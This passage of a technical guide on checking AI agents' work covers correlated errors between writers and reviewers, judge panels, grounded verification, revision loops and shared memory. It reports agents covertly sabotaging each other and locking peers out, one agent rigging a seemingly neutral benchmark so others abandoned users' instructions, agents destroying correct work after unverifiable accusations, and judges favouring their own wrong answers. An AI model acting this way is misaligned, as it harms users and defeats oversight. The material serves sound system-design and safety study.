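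That is about three times as many finds per token, but the separate agents had to search within the core code, and roughly half of the swarm's finds were outside it. Within the core code, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable per token. The methods had only 12 finds in common, so running both would have uncovered far more than running the separate agents alone. The swarm's agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of vulnerability.

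This result is evidence against the idea that links between agents generally make a team worse, but it doesn't show that reinforcing is better than checking. The swarm's agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter decided whether each finding was new and valid. The agents also didn't depend on each other's work, so a bug that one agent missed did not mislead the rest.

Agents found it harder to depend on each other's work. Anthropic also had swarms of up to 80 agents build a fantasy game for 12 hours. In the 80-agent swarms, agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 code changes, respectively, but these often conflicted, and the agents abandoned most of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files extensively and still got most of their changes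 accepted.

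## Choosing a checker that makes different mistakes

A checker will usually approve a writer's mistake if it would have made the same one. The mistake then reaches the next reader with an approval attached, which makes it more convincing. The link between writer and checker is reinforcing for mistakes they share, no matter how many other mistakes the checker catches.

Suppose a system gets 10 per cent of cases wrong and a checker catches 80 per cent of errors of every kind, leaving 2 per cent of cases wrong. If the checker instead shares half of the system's errors and always misses those, but still catches 80 per cent of the rest, the shared errors leave 5 per cent of cases wrong and the others leave 1 per cent, for a total of 6 per cent. Catching every unshared error would only reduce that to 5 per cent. Testing the checker with planted errors might still suggest a detection rate of 80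 per cent, because planted errors often fall outside the shared blind spot.

### Independent programs with the same faults

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, the versions run side by side, and the majority's output counts as correct. The method relies on the versions failing on different inputs. To test whether they do, Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities each write a version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile.

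Every program passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random cases. All 27 were right more than 99 per cent of the time, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when their separate failure rates would give about 126 if the failures were independent. Four students, for example, had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which can give wrong answers when a computer rounds the numbers. The students had been told not to discuss the work, and Knight and Leveson did not think the written requirements were to blame, so the shared mistakes may have come from parts of the problem that are hard for everyone.

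In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI agents had written in three programming languages, using models from several companies. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected. In the most common fault, a program calculated the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

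Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio that voted. However, one program caused more than half of all the failures. Without it, the single programs would have averaged about 173, so most of the gain came from outvoting that program. The worst trios still failed 419 times because two of their members failed on the same inputs.

### How often models share a mistake

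Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On the first, which had 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On the second, which had 349 models and usually ten options per question, the models matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 12.7 per cent for random picks.

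Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the larger leaderboard, and a shared architecture added another 7.6. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even across companies and architectures. Mistakes in the answer keys may explain part of this, since two models that both give the right answer are both marked wrong when the key is wrong. If the rest of the effect is real, then when a writer and its reviewer are upgraded together, the writer will make fewer errors but the reviewer will miss a larger share of them.

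Shared errors also distort scores when one model marks another. Suppose a judge marks against its own answers, which are right on 80 of 100 questions. A weaker model gets 60 of those 80 right, and both are wrong on the other 20. If they give the same wrong answer to 60 per cent of those 20, the judge marks 12 wrong answers as right and the model scores 72 instead of 60. At the same rate of agreement, a stronger model that gets the judge's 80 right and ten more would score 86 instead of 90, because the judge would reject the ten extra right answers and accept six of the ten wrong ones. The measured gap between the two models would be 14 points instead of 30. Kim, Garg and colleagues found the same pattern in the leaderboard data, where judges underrated stronger models and overrated weaker ones, especially those from their own company.

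### Nine judges with about two votes

A panel of judges seems a natural remedy because different judges may have different blind spots. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven companies. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, the answer that most of 100 people had given counted as correct.

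Kohli wrote down each judge's results as a list of ones for errors and zeros for correct answers, then calculated the correlation between every two lists. This correlation, φ, is 1 if two judges err on exactly the same items and 0 if their errors are unrelated. It averaged 0.391. With k judges, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

This panel of nine judges has 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. When agents' errors are correlated, averaging reduces drift by a factor equal to the square root of the same expression. Five judges already give 1.95 effective votes, and adding more judges with this correlation can't raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

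The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8. On two similar sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94 per cent of the time on the main set. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent for independent judges. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11 per cent of the lost accuracy, apart from one unstable method that did better on one set but worse than plain voting on another.

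These questions may exaggerate the problem. People disagreed about many of them, so some "errors" are defensible readings that several models shared. On the 179 items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the panel had 2.67 effective votes, which is better but still far from nine. Panels of ten people had between 4.0 and 5.8, although that comparison favours people because their majority defined the right answer. The result also held when the panel chose the better of two chatbot replies. On that task it was 92.7 per cent accurate and had 1.99 effective votes.

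### The same model with a new prompt

The easiest checker to set up is a second copy of the model that did the work, with instructions to look for mistakes. Rewording the prompt barely changed the correlation between judges in Kohli's panel, which had between 2.15 and 2.18 effective votes regardless of the wording or order of the options. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the number of effective votes to 1.94.

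A copy has a further weakness: it tends to favour its own output, which is called self-preference. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about medical images, then judge the proposed answers in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71 per cent of their own wrong answers. To test whether they were simply lenient towards wrong answers in general, the researchers also had each model judge the others' wrong answers, with authorship hidden. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it was the model's own. A model that accepts 60 per cent of other models' errors would therefore accept 78 to 93 per cent of comparable errors of its own.

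When the model solved the problem again without seeing the proposed answer, its new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it in 79 per cent of cases. Extra rounds of review didn't help much. After five rounds of feedback from the same model, between 67 and 96 per cent of initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and had the checker's approval. The models corrected at most 5.9 per cent.

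A narrower question worked somewhat better. The model named one visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative, and a fresh copy described that detail without seeing either answer. This check withdrew approval from 24 per cent of the wrong answers the model had accepted and 12 per cent of the right ones. Medical images are unusually hard, since the same models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points less often on general images.

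### A model from another family

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared self-checking with checking by related and unrelated models, using 37 models and nine sets of problems. It measured verifier gain, which is the share of approved answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. Suppose a solver gets 60 out of 100 answers right, and a checker approves 90 per cent of the right answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. The checker approves 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so 82 per cent of approved answers are right and the gain is 22 points. If it approved 71 per cent of the wrong answers, as the medical models did, the gain would be under 6 points.

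Models gained least from checking themselves and most from a checker from another family. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Training models to reason made them better at checking unrelated models but worse at checking themselves. The strongest families probably had little left to gain from self-checking because they already checked their work while solving. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96 per cent of their solutions, compared with 1 to 2 per cent for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

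Kohli's results look less favourable to mixing families. Two judges from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, hardly more than the average of 0.39 for judges from different companies. The most similar pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel with the best judge from each company had only 1.93 effective votes. But the judges read sentences that people had written, so none could favour its own work. Changing the checker's family therefore seems to reduce self-preference without removing the misconceptions that most models share.

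The overlap between checkers' errors also depends on the task. In Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, models checked research reports and coding work against concrete yes-or-no requirements. The errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16.1 and 20.6 per cent. If two models erred independently, each on 10 per cent of cases, they would share about 5 per cent of their combined errors. Some correlation therefore probably remained, but much less than the nine-judge panel might suggest. A designer may get more independence by splitting "is this report good?" into requirements a judge can check against the text than by adding another judge.

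The best checker for today's writer may also do worse once that writer is upgraded. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that weak models' mistakes were easier to catch because weak models made more surface-level errors, such as contradicting themselves, than stronger models did.

### Separate evidence

Two unrelated models can still make the same mistake if they read the same misleading material. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) gave five analyst agents a social-media feed in which every post was truthful but the selection suggested a rumour. In one case, posts about a siege mentioned hostages and a count of 13, and the agents concluded that there were 13 hostages, although no post said so.

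When the analysts voted, the majority accepted 60 to 75 per cent of the rumours, depending on the models. A judge that read the analysts' reports and the same feed accepted 58 to 70 per cent. The reports contained no new evidence, so five analysts who agreed were only repeating the same misreading. The researchers had arranged the posts to mislead, so an ordinary feed should cause fewer such errors. Accuracy rose by 5.6 to 29 percentage points when a monitor first reported whether any single post directly established the claim.

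If the reviewer in the report-writing team reads only the searcher's notes, where the 105,000 looks well supported, it is in the same position as the judge. Opening the chart would give it separate evidence. This is grounded verification, which means comparing a claim with a trusted source instead of asking a model whether the claim sounds right.

*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) measured how much grounding adds when the judges stay the same. Three small models from different companies judged factual claims, half of which contained an altered number. Of the altered claims that a stronger model could detect, the three judges unanimously accepted 15.9 per cent, about three times as many as expected if their errors were independent. When given a trusted reference, they never unanimously accepted any of these claims. The table compares ways of deciding when to supply the reference, in tests of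 300 claims.

| When the judges get a reference | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Judge calls with a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never, majority decides | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 |
| When they disagree | 20.1% | 76.2% | 420 |
| When the majority accepts the claim | 0% | 58.1% | 454 |
| Always | 0% | 100% | 900 |

Many deployments send a case to a stronger check only when the first checkers disagree. Here, that rule left every unanimous error in place, because a shared mistake produces no disagreement. Sending only approvals to the grounded check removed all the false claims at about half the cost of checking everything, but it left in place the judges' wrongful rejections of 42 per cent of true claims. This approach suits deployments where a false approval does far more harm than a needless rejection.

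Larger judges had the same weakness. Without references, a panel of models with 27 to 72 billion parameters accepted 44 of 190 false scientific claims. It accepted only two when the full abstract of the relevant paper was available for each claim it had approved. Poor references led the small judges to accept fewer true claims. When their evidence came from a simple keyword search, they accepted about 2 per cent of false scientific claims instead of 21, but only about 30 per cent of true ones instead of 60.

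References can also make judges miss errors. Some test claims contradicted themselves, so a judge needed no outside source to reject them. The panel accepted 1.3 per cent of these claims without references and 13.8 per cent when every claim came with one. Perhaps the judges concentrated on comparing the claim with the reference and overlooked the contradiction.

### Tests and proofs

A program that tests the output does not reason like a language model. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, ranks the available checks by strength: formal proof checkers first, then executable tests and physical experiments, and a model's own opinion last. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules, so it rejects an argument that is persuasive but invalid.

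A proof assistant can confirm only the statement it is given, and a model that misread the request may have written that statement. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) compared pairs of AI-written formal specifications for programming tasks. When both specifications in a pair were wrong, they had the same wrong meaning 25.2 per cent of the time on one set of tasks and 10.1 per cent on another. Writing the two specifications in different languages lowered these rates to 21.9 and 5.7 per cent. Tests have the same limitation. If one model misunderstands a requirement and then writes both the program and its tests, the program will pass.

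Automatic checks also repeat their mistakes. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), a verifier marked eight answers to each question, all from one small model. Its errors on answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.53, so by the formula above the eight verdicts were equivalent to 1.7 independent ones. The errors clustered on answers that are hard to parse, such as fractions, roots and intervals. A system that retries until such a check passes therefore gets fewer independent checks than it makes attempts.

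### What each option costs

| Checker | Errors it can still share with the system | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, new prompt | Most of them | At least one more model call per output |
| Model from another family | Common misconceptions and misleading evidence | One more call, and a second model to test and maintain |
| Separate evidence | Mistakes in the source, or in reading it | Finding a trusted source for each claim |
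| Executable test or formal proof | A misreading of what the test should require | Writing an exact test or statement, which many tasks don't allow |

Model calls are usually a small part of the cost of grounding. Zhou and Lin estimate that theirs cost about a thousandth of a cent per claim, so nearly all the expense came from obtaining references. They also estimate that grounding the approvals is better than using no references if one reference costs less than 16 to 42 per cent of the harm from a false approval, depending on the type of claim. A reviewer could therefore check the sales figure in every market report against its source and use a cheaper check for the adjectives.

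### Measuring correlation before deployment

Different brand names, or outputs that look different, do not establish that two systems fail on different cases. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) accordingly measures how differently programs are written separately from whether they fail on the same inputs. A designer can measure shared failures directly:

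1. Run the system on cases typical of its intended use, and have people mark the outputs right or wrong from the original sources. If a model does the marking, any errors it shares with the system will be invisible.
2. Have each candidate checker judge every output alone, since discussion makes checkers' errors more alike.
3. Work out how often each checker approves the system's wrong outputs and rejects its right ones. Repeat this with wrong outputs from an unrelated system, to see whether the checker is especially lenient towards this one.
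4. For two or more checkers, count the wrong outputs that all of them approve, and compare this with the product of their separate miss rates.
5. Calculate how many errors would remain in the whole deployment, and compare that with the cost of each option.

Suppose there are 200 wrong outputs and two checkers each miss 40 of them, or 20 per cent. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss about 8 of the same outputs. If both miss 24, that is three times as many, and the correlation is (0.12 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8), or 0.5. The pair is then worth 1.33 independent votes. Even if either checker can block an output, adding the second cuts the share of missed errors from 20 per cent to 12 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if their misses were unrelated.

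Published warning levels give different results for this pair. Kohli advises caution when the effective number of votes is less than half the number of judges, but two checkers with positively correlated errors count as at least one vote, so this rule can never flag such a pair. Zhou and Lin treat a panel as risky if the correlation of its misses exceeds 0.15, joint misses are more than 1.5 times as common as expected, and chance is an unlikely explanation. Their rule would flag this pair, and it flagged their own panel in at least eight of ten trials on every set of human-written benchmark claims. Grounding the approvals is therefore a reasonable default where references exist.

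Labelling takes the most work. Kohli's estimate settled after about 200 items, but the judges in that study were wrong about a third of the time. A system that errs on 10 per cent of cases produces only 20 wrong outputs in 200, and if a checker misses four of them, its true miss rate could be anywhere from 6 to 44 per cent. Collecting 200 wrong outputs would require labelling about 2,000 cases. Peng and colleagues needed about 500 hours of skilled work for 2,458 labels, or 12 minutes each. At that rate, 2,000 cases would take about 400 hours. Using past incidents and deliberately difficult cases can reduce that time, as long as the errors are ones the system really makes.

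The measurement also goes out of date. In one of Zhou and Lin's tests, a panel qualified as low-risk on self-contradictory claims, but then began receiving false claims with altered numbers instead. Without a new measurement, it kept its low-risk rating and accepted up to 42.9 per cent of the false claims. A new model, prompt or kind of task is therefore a reason to label a fresh sample.

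## Keeping checks from causing instability

Even a checker that misses few errors can make a deployment worse. Its false alarms can lead a writer to introduce errors into correct work, and its corrections can arrive so late that they move a draft further from its target. Agents with incompatible instructions can also appear to be checking each other when they are only undoing each other's work.

AI systems already review a lot of each other's output. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) counted 248,641 proposed code changes that an AI agent wrote and at least one AI tool reviewed. The number rose from about 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to about 80,000 in the third. People may also have reviewed these changes.

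### Where false alarms leave the error rate

Suppose a checker catches 80 per cent of errors and the writer repairs all of those. The checker also flags 10 per cent of correct outputs, and revision spoils half of them, so 5 per cent of correct outputs become wrong. If a share e of outputs is wrong before a round of checking, the share afterwards is

0.2e + 0.05(1 − e) = 0.05 + 0.15e

The share stops changing when e = 0.05 / 0.85, or about 5.9 per cent.

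| Wrong at the start | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.5% | 6.0% | 5.9% |
| 2% | 5.3% | 5.8% | 5.9% |

The loop is very stable, since each round removes 85 per cent of the distance between the system's error rate and 5.9 per cent. The same checker therefore helps a system that errs 10 per cent of the time and harms one that errs 2 per cent of the time. It will even cancel out an improvement in the writer. False alarms thus reduce accuracy without making the loop unstable.

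If each round corrects a share r of wrong outputs and makes a share s of right ones wrong, the error rate settles at s / (r + s). In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived an equivalent formula for models that revise their own answers. Using the two rates estimated from a single round, they closely predicted the accuracy of eight models over five rounds. Changing the starting accuracy did not change the final accuracy.

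The formula assumes that r and s don't change between rounds. In practice, the checker cannot detect many of the errors that survive one check, so later rounds will probably repair fewer than 80 per cent of them.

Reducing false alarms can lower the error rate more than catching more errors does. If the checker in the example caught every error, the error rate would still settle at 4.8 per cent. If it caught only 80 per cent of errors, but revision spoiled just 1 per cent of correct outputs, the rate would settle at 1.2 per cent, and the check would help even the system that errs 2 per cent of the time.

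### How often reviewers over-correct

In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), six models reviewed short Python and Java programs. They rejected 10.6 per cent of the programs labelled correct when they gave only a verdict, and 16.0 per cent when they also had to explain the problem and fix it. But many of these programs had real defects, which the reviewers had often named. With corrected labels, the rates fell to 3.7 and 5.9 per cent. Measuring false alarms against inaccurate labels will therefore count some correct rejections as mistakes.

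Farrag also ran the reviewers' fixes. Of 406 fixes to supposedly correct programs, 17.5 per cent failed the tests or did not run, and the share rose to 28.9 per cent after Farrag excluded programs with real defects. When reviewers correctly rejected a buggy program, their fix passed the tests 93.1 per cent of the time. With the corrected labels, a loop with these rates would repair about 92 per cent of wrong programs and break about 1.7 per cent of correct ones, so its error rate would settle at about 1.8 per cent. These reviewers should therefore help most writers of short programs with clear requirements. Other tasks may be harder. Farrag cites a test in which twelve current models rejected between 2 and 59 per cent of correct chip designs.

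Models that revise their own answers without new evidence do more damage. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested 29 open-weight models on reading comprehension, arithmetic and causal reasoning. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. The table shows four of Zhang's cases, and its last column applies the formula to the measured rates.

| Model and task | Wrong at the start | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Wrong after one revision | Settling level |
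|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 82.6% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 57.0% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, arithmetic | 20.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 14.0% | 8.0% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, reading | 14.2% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 12.4% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, reading | 10.7% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 11.8% | 13.5% |

Llama-3.1-8B changed almost a fifth of its right answers to wrong ones but still improved greatly, because it had so many wrong answers to correct. Llama-3.1-70B spoiled a much smaller share of its right answers but got worse, because it started below its settling level. In a comparison of five prompts on the reading task, more forceful instructions to change answers also increased harmful changes more than helpful ones.

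An agent may also give in to an objection that it cannot check. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on 14 models tasks in which their finished work was correct. A message then blamed that work for a later problem, and the agents had no access to the facts that would have settled the matter. They damaged correct work in up to 60 per cent of runs, depending on the model. In one case, an agent removed a website's security certificate even though it had recognised that no replacement was available and that removal would disable secure connections. Most of these accusations did not come from AI reviewers, but a mistaken comment from an AI reviewer could have a similar effect.

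To test for this problem, a designer can give the checker outputs already known to be right or wrong, let the writer revise them, and measure the share of wrong outputs that become right (r) and the share of right outputs that become wrong (s). The check is worth running only if the writer's error rate is above s / (r + s).

The main remedy is to stop objections from automatically overriding the original output. Farrag tested a filter that, when a program is rejected, runs the original and the proposed fix on the same inputs. It overturns the rejection if the fix behaves identically or fails where the original works. The filter cut the rejection rate for correct Python programs from 12.5 to 8.6 per cent. Mao and colleagues reduced the damage from false accusations by 74 per cent with a gate in the software around the agent.

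Another option is to revise only answers that look doubtful. In Zhang's tests, revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's reading accuracy from 80.8 to 72.3 per cent, while revising only the answers chosen by a classifier raised it to 86.0. On the causal task, however, revising every answer would have raised another model's accuracy from 56.1 to 83.7 per cent, but the classifier left it at 56.1. A selective rule therefore needs to be compared with both always revising and never revising.

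### Corrections that arrive late

Let x(t) be the number of words by which a draft exceeds its target in round t. If the writer applies a correction of strength k, based on a draft from m rounds earlier, then

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−m)

With k = 1, the writer tries to remove exactly the excess that the reviewer reported. Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0*, gives the exact condition for the excess to die away:

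0 < k < 2 cos(mπ / (2m + 1))

Matsunaga credits this result to Kuruklis and to Simon Levin and Robert May, the ecologist who found the circle of eigenvalues. The upper limit on k is 2 without delay, 1 with a delay of one round and about 0.62 with a delay of two. The table shows what happens to a draft that suddenly becomes 100 words too long.

| Strength and delay | Round 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
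|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1, no delay | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k = 1, one round late | 100 | 100 | 0 | −100 | −100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| k = 1, two rounds late | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | −100 | −200 | −200 | −100 | 100 | 300 |
| k = 0.5, one round late | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 | −25 | −25 | −12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

A reviewer that is right about every draft it reads can still cause endless or growing swings in the work if the writer applies its comments to a later draft. This can happen when reviews wait in a queue, or when the writer keeps working without waiting for them. The number of rounds of revision the writer completes before a review arrives matters more than the time that passes. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that the median wait for a first AI review was between one and five minutes, but a fast agent could make several changes in that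 time.

A tester can look for this by recording which draft each comment refers to and which draft the writer changes in response. If comments often refer to old drafts and the requests alternate between "shorten" and "expand", delay is a likely cause. The simplest remedy is to make the writer wait for the review, or to discard comments on old drafts. If neither is possible, the corrections must be weaker. *At Stability's Edge* (2019) derives the same limit for training neural networks with delayed updates, and recommends making each update smaller in proportion to the delay. For example, increasing the delay from five rounds to ten lowers the limit from about 0.28 to 0.15.

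### Critic loops that never finish

Documented endless loops between agents usually come from the lack of an effective stopping rule, a simpler cause than delay. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for *When Agents Do Not Stop* and confirmed 68 loops, across 47 projects, that could keep running without an effective limit. The most common type, with 17 cases, was a retry loop in which a failed check sends the work back to the model or tool that produced it.

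For example, the planner in a project called LiteRAG requests a plan from a model and, if the program can't read the plan or rejects it, requests another, with no limit on attempts. NVIDIA's ai-virtual-assistant had a similar loop. If the model returned an empty answer, the program added a request for "a real output" to the conversation and tried again, so the text it sent to the model grew each time. Hou and colleagues found these loops by reading code, so the 68 cases show what could happen but don't measure how often it does.

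In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers deliberately set two agents talking to each other, and the resulting loop lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. That is not many tokens for nine days, so a spending alarm might not have gone off.

Even a loop with a clear goal can take a long time if the reviewer has many chances to object. Suppose a reviewer checks 20 requirements and has a 10 per cent chance of raising a false alarm on each. If the false alarms are independent, a perfect draft passes a review with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, so it needs about eight reviews on average. The draft may also get worse during those reviews, because each false alarm is a request to change something that was already right.

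Noisy scores could also cause a rule such as "revise until the score stops rising" to end a useful loop too early or prolong a useless one. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) had seven models write projects and grade them. When a grader scored the same final submission three times, its scores differed by almost 4 percentage points on average. About half of the score changes between rounds were within the grader's own noise.

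A good test is to give the loop a task it cannot complete, such as a report with two contradictory requirements, and see whether it stops. The tester should also check that the limit covers the whole loop. As Hou and colleagues point out, a cap on the turns inside one agent call does not limit an outer loop that keeps making new calls.

Some loops need more than a limit on the number of rounds. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a detector for repeated calls, which its developers added after they saw agents repeatedly try to read a file that did not exist. Their existing round limits were too coarse to catch this. A detector for identical calls would probably miss a writer and reviewer that reword the same dispute, so it also helps to track whether the list of unresolved objections is getting shorter.

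### Three agents and one codebase

No reviewer can settle a dispute between agents with incompatible instructions. Anthropic tested such a case by giving three copies of one model access to the same Python program and telling each copy to rewrite it in a different programming language. None of the copies knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

Every model it tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents sabotaged each other's work, sometimes covertly, while protecting their own. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups:

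- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent stopped taking part.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- **Not settled:** the conflict was still going on at the end.

With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The truce rate overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because in some episodes one agent locked the others out before restoring their access and negotiating. Anthropic warns that more capable models can also take forceful action more quickly.

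A truce may not give users what they wanted either. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best. One agent, whose language was Rust, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents then accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

These agents were opposing rather than checking each other. A checker stops objecting once the error is fixed, but the agent that had to produce a Go version had as much reason to remove a flawless Rust version as a broken one. No single version could satisfy all three instructions, so a more accurate reviewer would not have helped. In the episodes that ended in force or passivity, one side dominated, as the theory of coupled systems predicts for mutual opposition.

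A designer can tell opposition from checking by asking what version of the other agent's output the objecting agent would accept. If there is none, the agents are in conflict. In the logs, one agent typically restores a change each time another removes it. Conflicts can also be less obvious, as when one reviewer of a market report insists on 500 words and another insists on including every regional figure, so that each may reject whatever the other approves. To address this, designers can compare the instructions of all agents that can change the same thing and resolve any contradictions before the agents start work.

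### Deciding when checking is over

Acceptance criteria should specify what a reviewer may and may not reject. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) lists common reasons why models reject correct code: they invent requirements, assume the wrong type of input, or object to the code's speed, style or rounding when nobody asked about them. For the market report, the criteria might be that every figure matches its source, every region appears and the text stays under 1,500 words. The reviewer could still suggest other changes, but these would not block the report. If each criterion had a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, a perfect report would pass its first review 73 per cent of the time with these three criteria, compared with 12 per cent with 20.

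A limit of one or two revisions is a reasonable default. In the example with a 10 per cent error rate, the first round removes 3.5 percentage points of error, the second about 0.5 and the third less than 0.1. Alexander's projects gained 13 points on average from the first revision and 5 from the second. The feedback explains only part of that gain, because writers given the same extra time and tool calls without feedback still reached 74 per cent on average, compared with 78 per cent for writers with feedback. Weaker graders generally didn't improve stronger writers' work, and 26 of the 294 revisions broke a submission that had worked.

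The evidence on longer revision loops is mixed. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tried up to five revisions on one set of questions and found that a model revising its own work stopped improving almost immediately. It recommends fresh attempts or external verification instead. But *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) found that further rounds kept correcting wrong answers while making few right ones wrong. A designer can allow more rounds if tests on the actual task show the same result.

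When a loop reaches its limit, the deployment should deliver the version that did best on the checks, which may not be the latest, and state which objections remain. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) recommends naming each way a loop can stop and never counting an error as success. Comparing versions also helps catch accidental damage. According to *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), deletions accounted for only 22 to 27 per cent of the damage that two recent Claude models did to documents over repeated edits. Most of the rest was wrong or distorted content, which a check for missing text would not find.

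Each shared resource, such as a file or a server, should have one agent or person with the final say over changes. Instructions alone may not be enough. When Anthropic had swarms of agents build a game, it told some of them to take assignments from a "CEO" agent, and this made little difference. Access rights are likely to work better, because they can allow other agents to propose changes but prevent them from making any. For the market report, a single editor could decide whether a missing regional figure matters more than the word limit.

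Some disputes need to go to a person. Only the people who instructed the three coding agents could say which language they wanted. In many of the episodes that ended in a truce, the agents explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. An agent that receives an accusation it can't check should likewise keep the existing work and ask for the missing evidence, which Mao and colleagues count as the correct response.

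Sending every objection to a person would be wasteful. Among 1,000 reports of which 2 per cent are wrong, the checker in the earlier example would flag 16 wrong reports and 98 right ones. A person who finds that six flags in seven are false may stop reading them carefully. It would be better to send only conflicts between instructions, irreversible changes, and objections that remain after the last permitted revision. The agents should leave the disputed work as it is until the person answers.

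## Controlling feedback through shared memory and training data

A limit on revision rounds ends a run, but the run's output may stay in a shared memory, a document collection or a training set. If another agent reads that output weeks later, or a new model trains on it, the feedback loop continues. People rarely notice these loops because each run looks normal.

### From a guess to a source

In October, the writer in the report-writing team has to explain a fall in sales and adds "probably because a rival cut its prices". Nothing the searcher found supports this. The reviewer concentrates on the figures and lets the sentence through, and the report goes into the archive. A program that summarises archived reports then shortens the sentence to "Sales fell because a rival cut its prices".

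In November the searcher finds the summary and passes it to the writer, who states the claim as fact and cites the October report. The reviewer opens the cited report, as it should, and finds the same claim there. By December the archive contains two reports that make the claim, the second based on the first, and still no evidence for it.

Memory systems are known to drop qualifiers such as "probably". *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) audited the long-term memories of personal assistants and found that writing to memory could make a proposal look confirmed when the user had never accepted it. *MemGuard* (2026) distinguishes unjustified inferences stored as facts from other memory errors, such as outdated entries and summaries that lose important details.

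An example in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) can be used to estimate this loop's gain. Three later readers each have a 50 per cent chance of selecting a stored claim, and a selected claim has a 20 per cent chance of being repaired before use. A false claim therefore leads to 3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 uses on average. If each use leaves a new copy for three more readers, the error spreads. To stop this, readers would have to repair more than a third of the false claims they select.

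### How a memory fills with its own errors

*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured such a loop with a single agent. The agent's memory started with ten records about an invented company, nine of which gave a figure with one wrong digit. At each of 150 steps, the agent received eight records at random, answered a question about the figure and added its answer to the memory without deleting anything.

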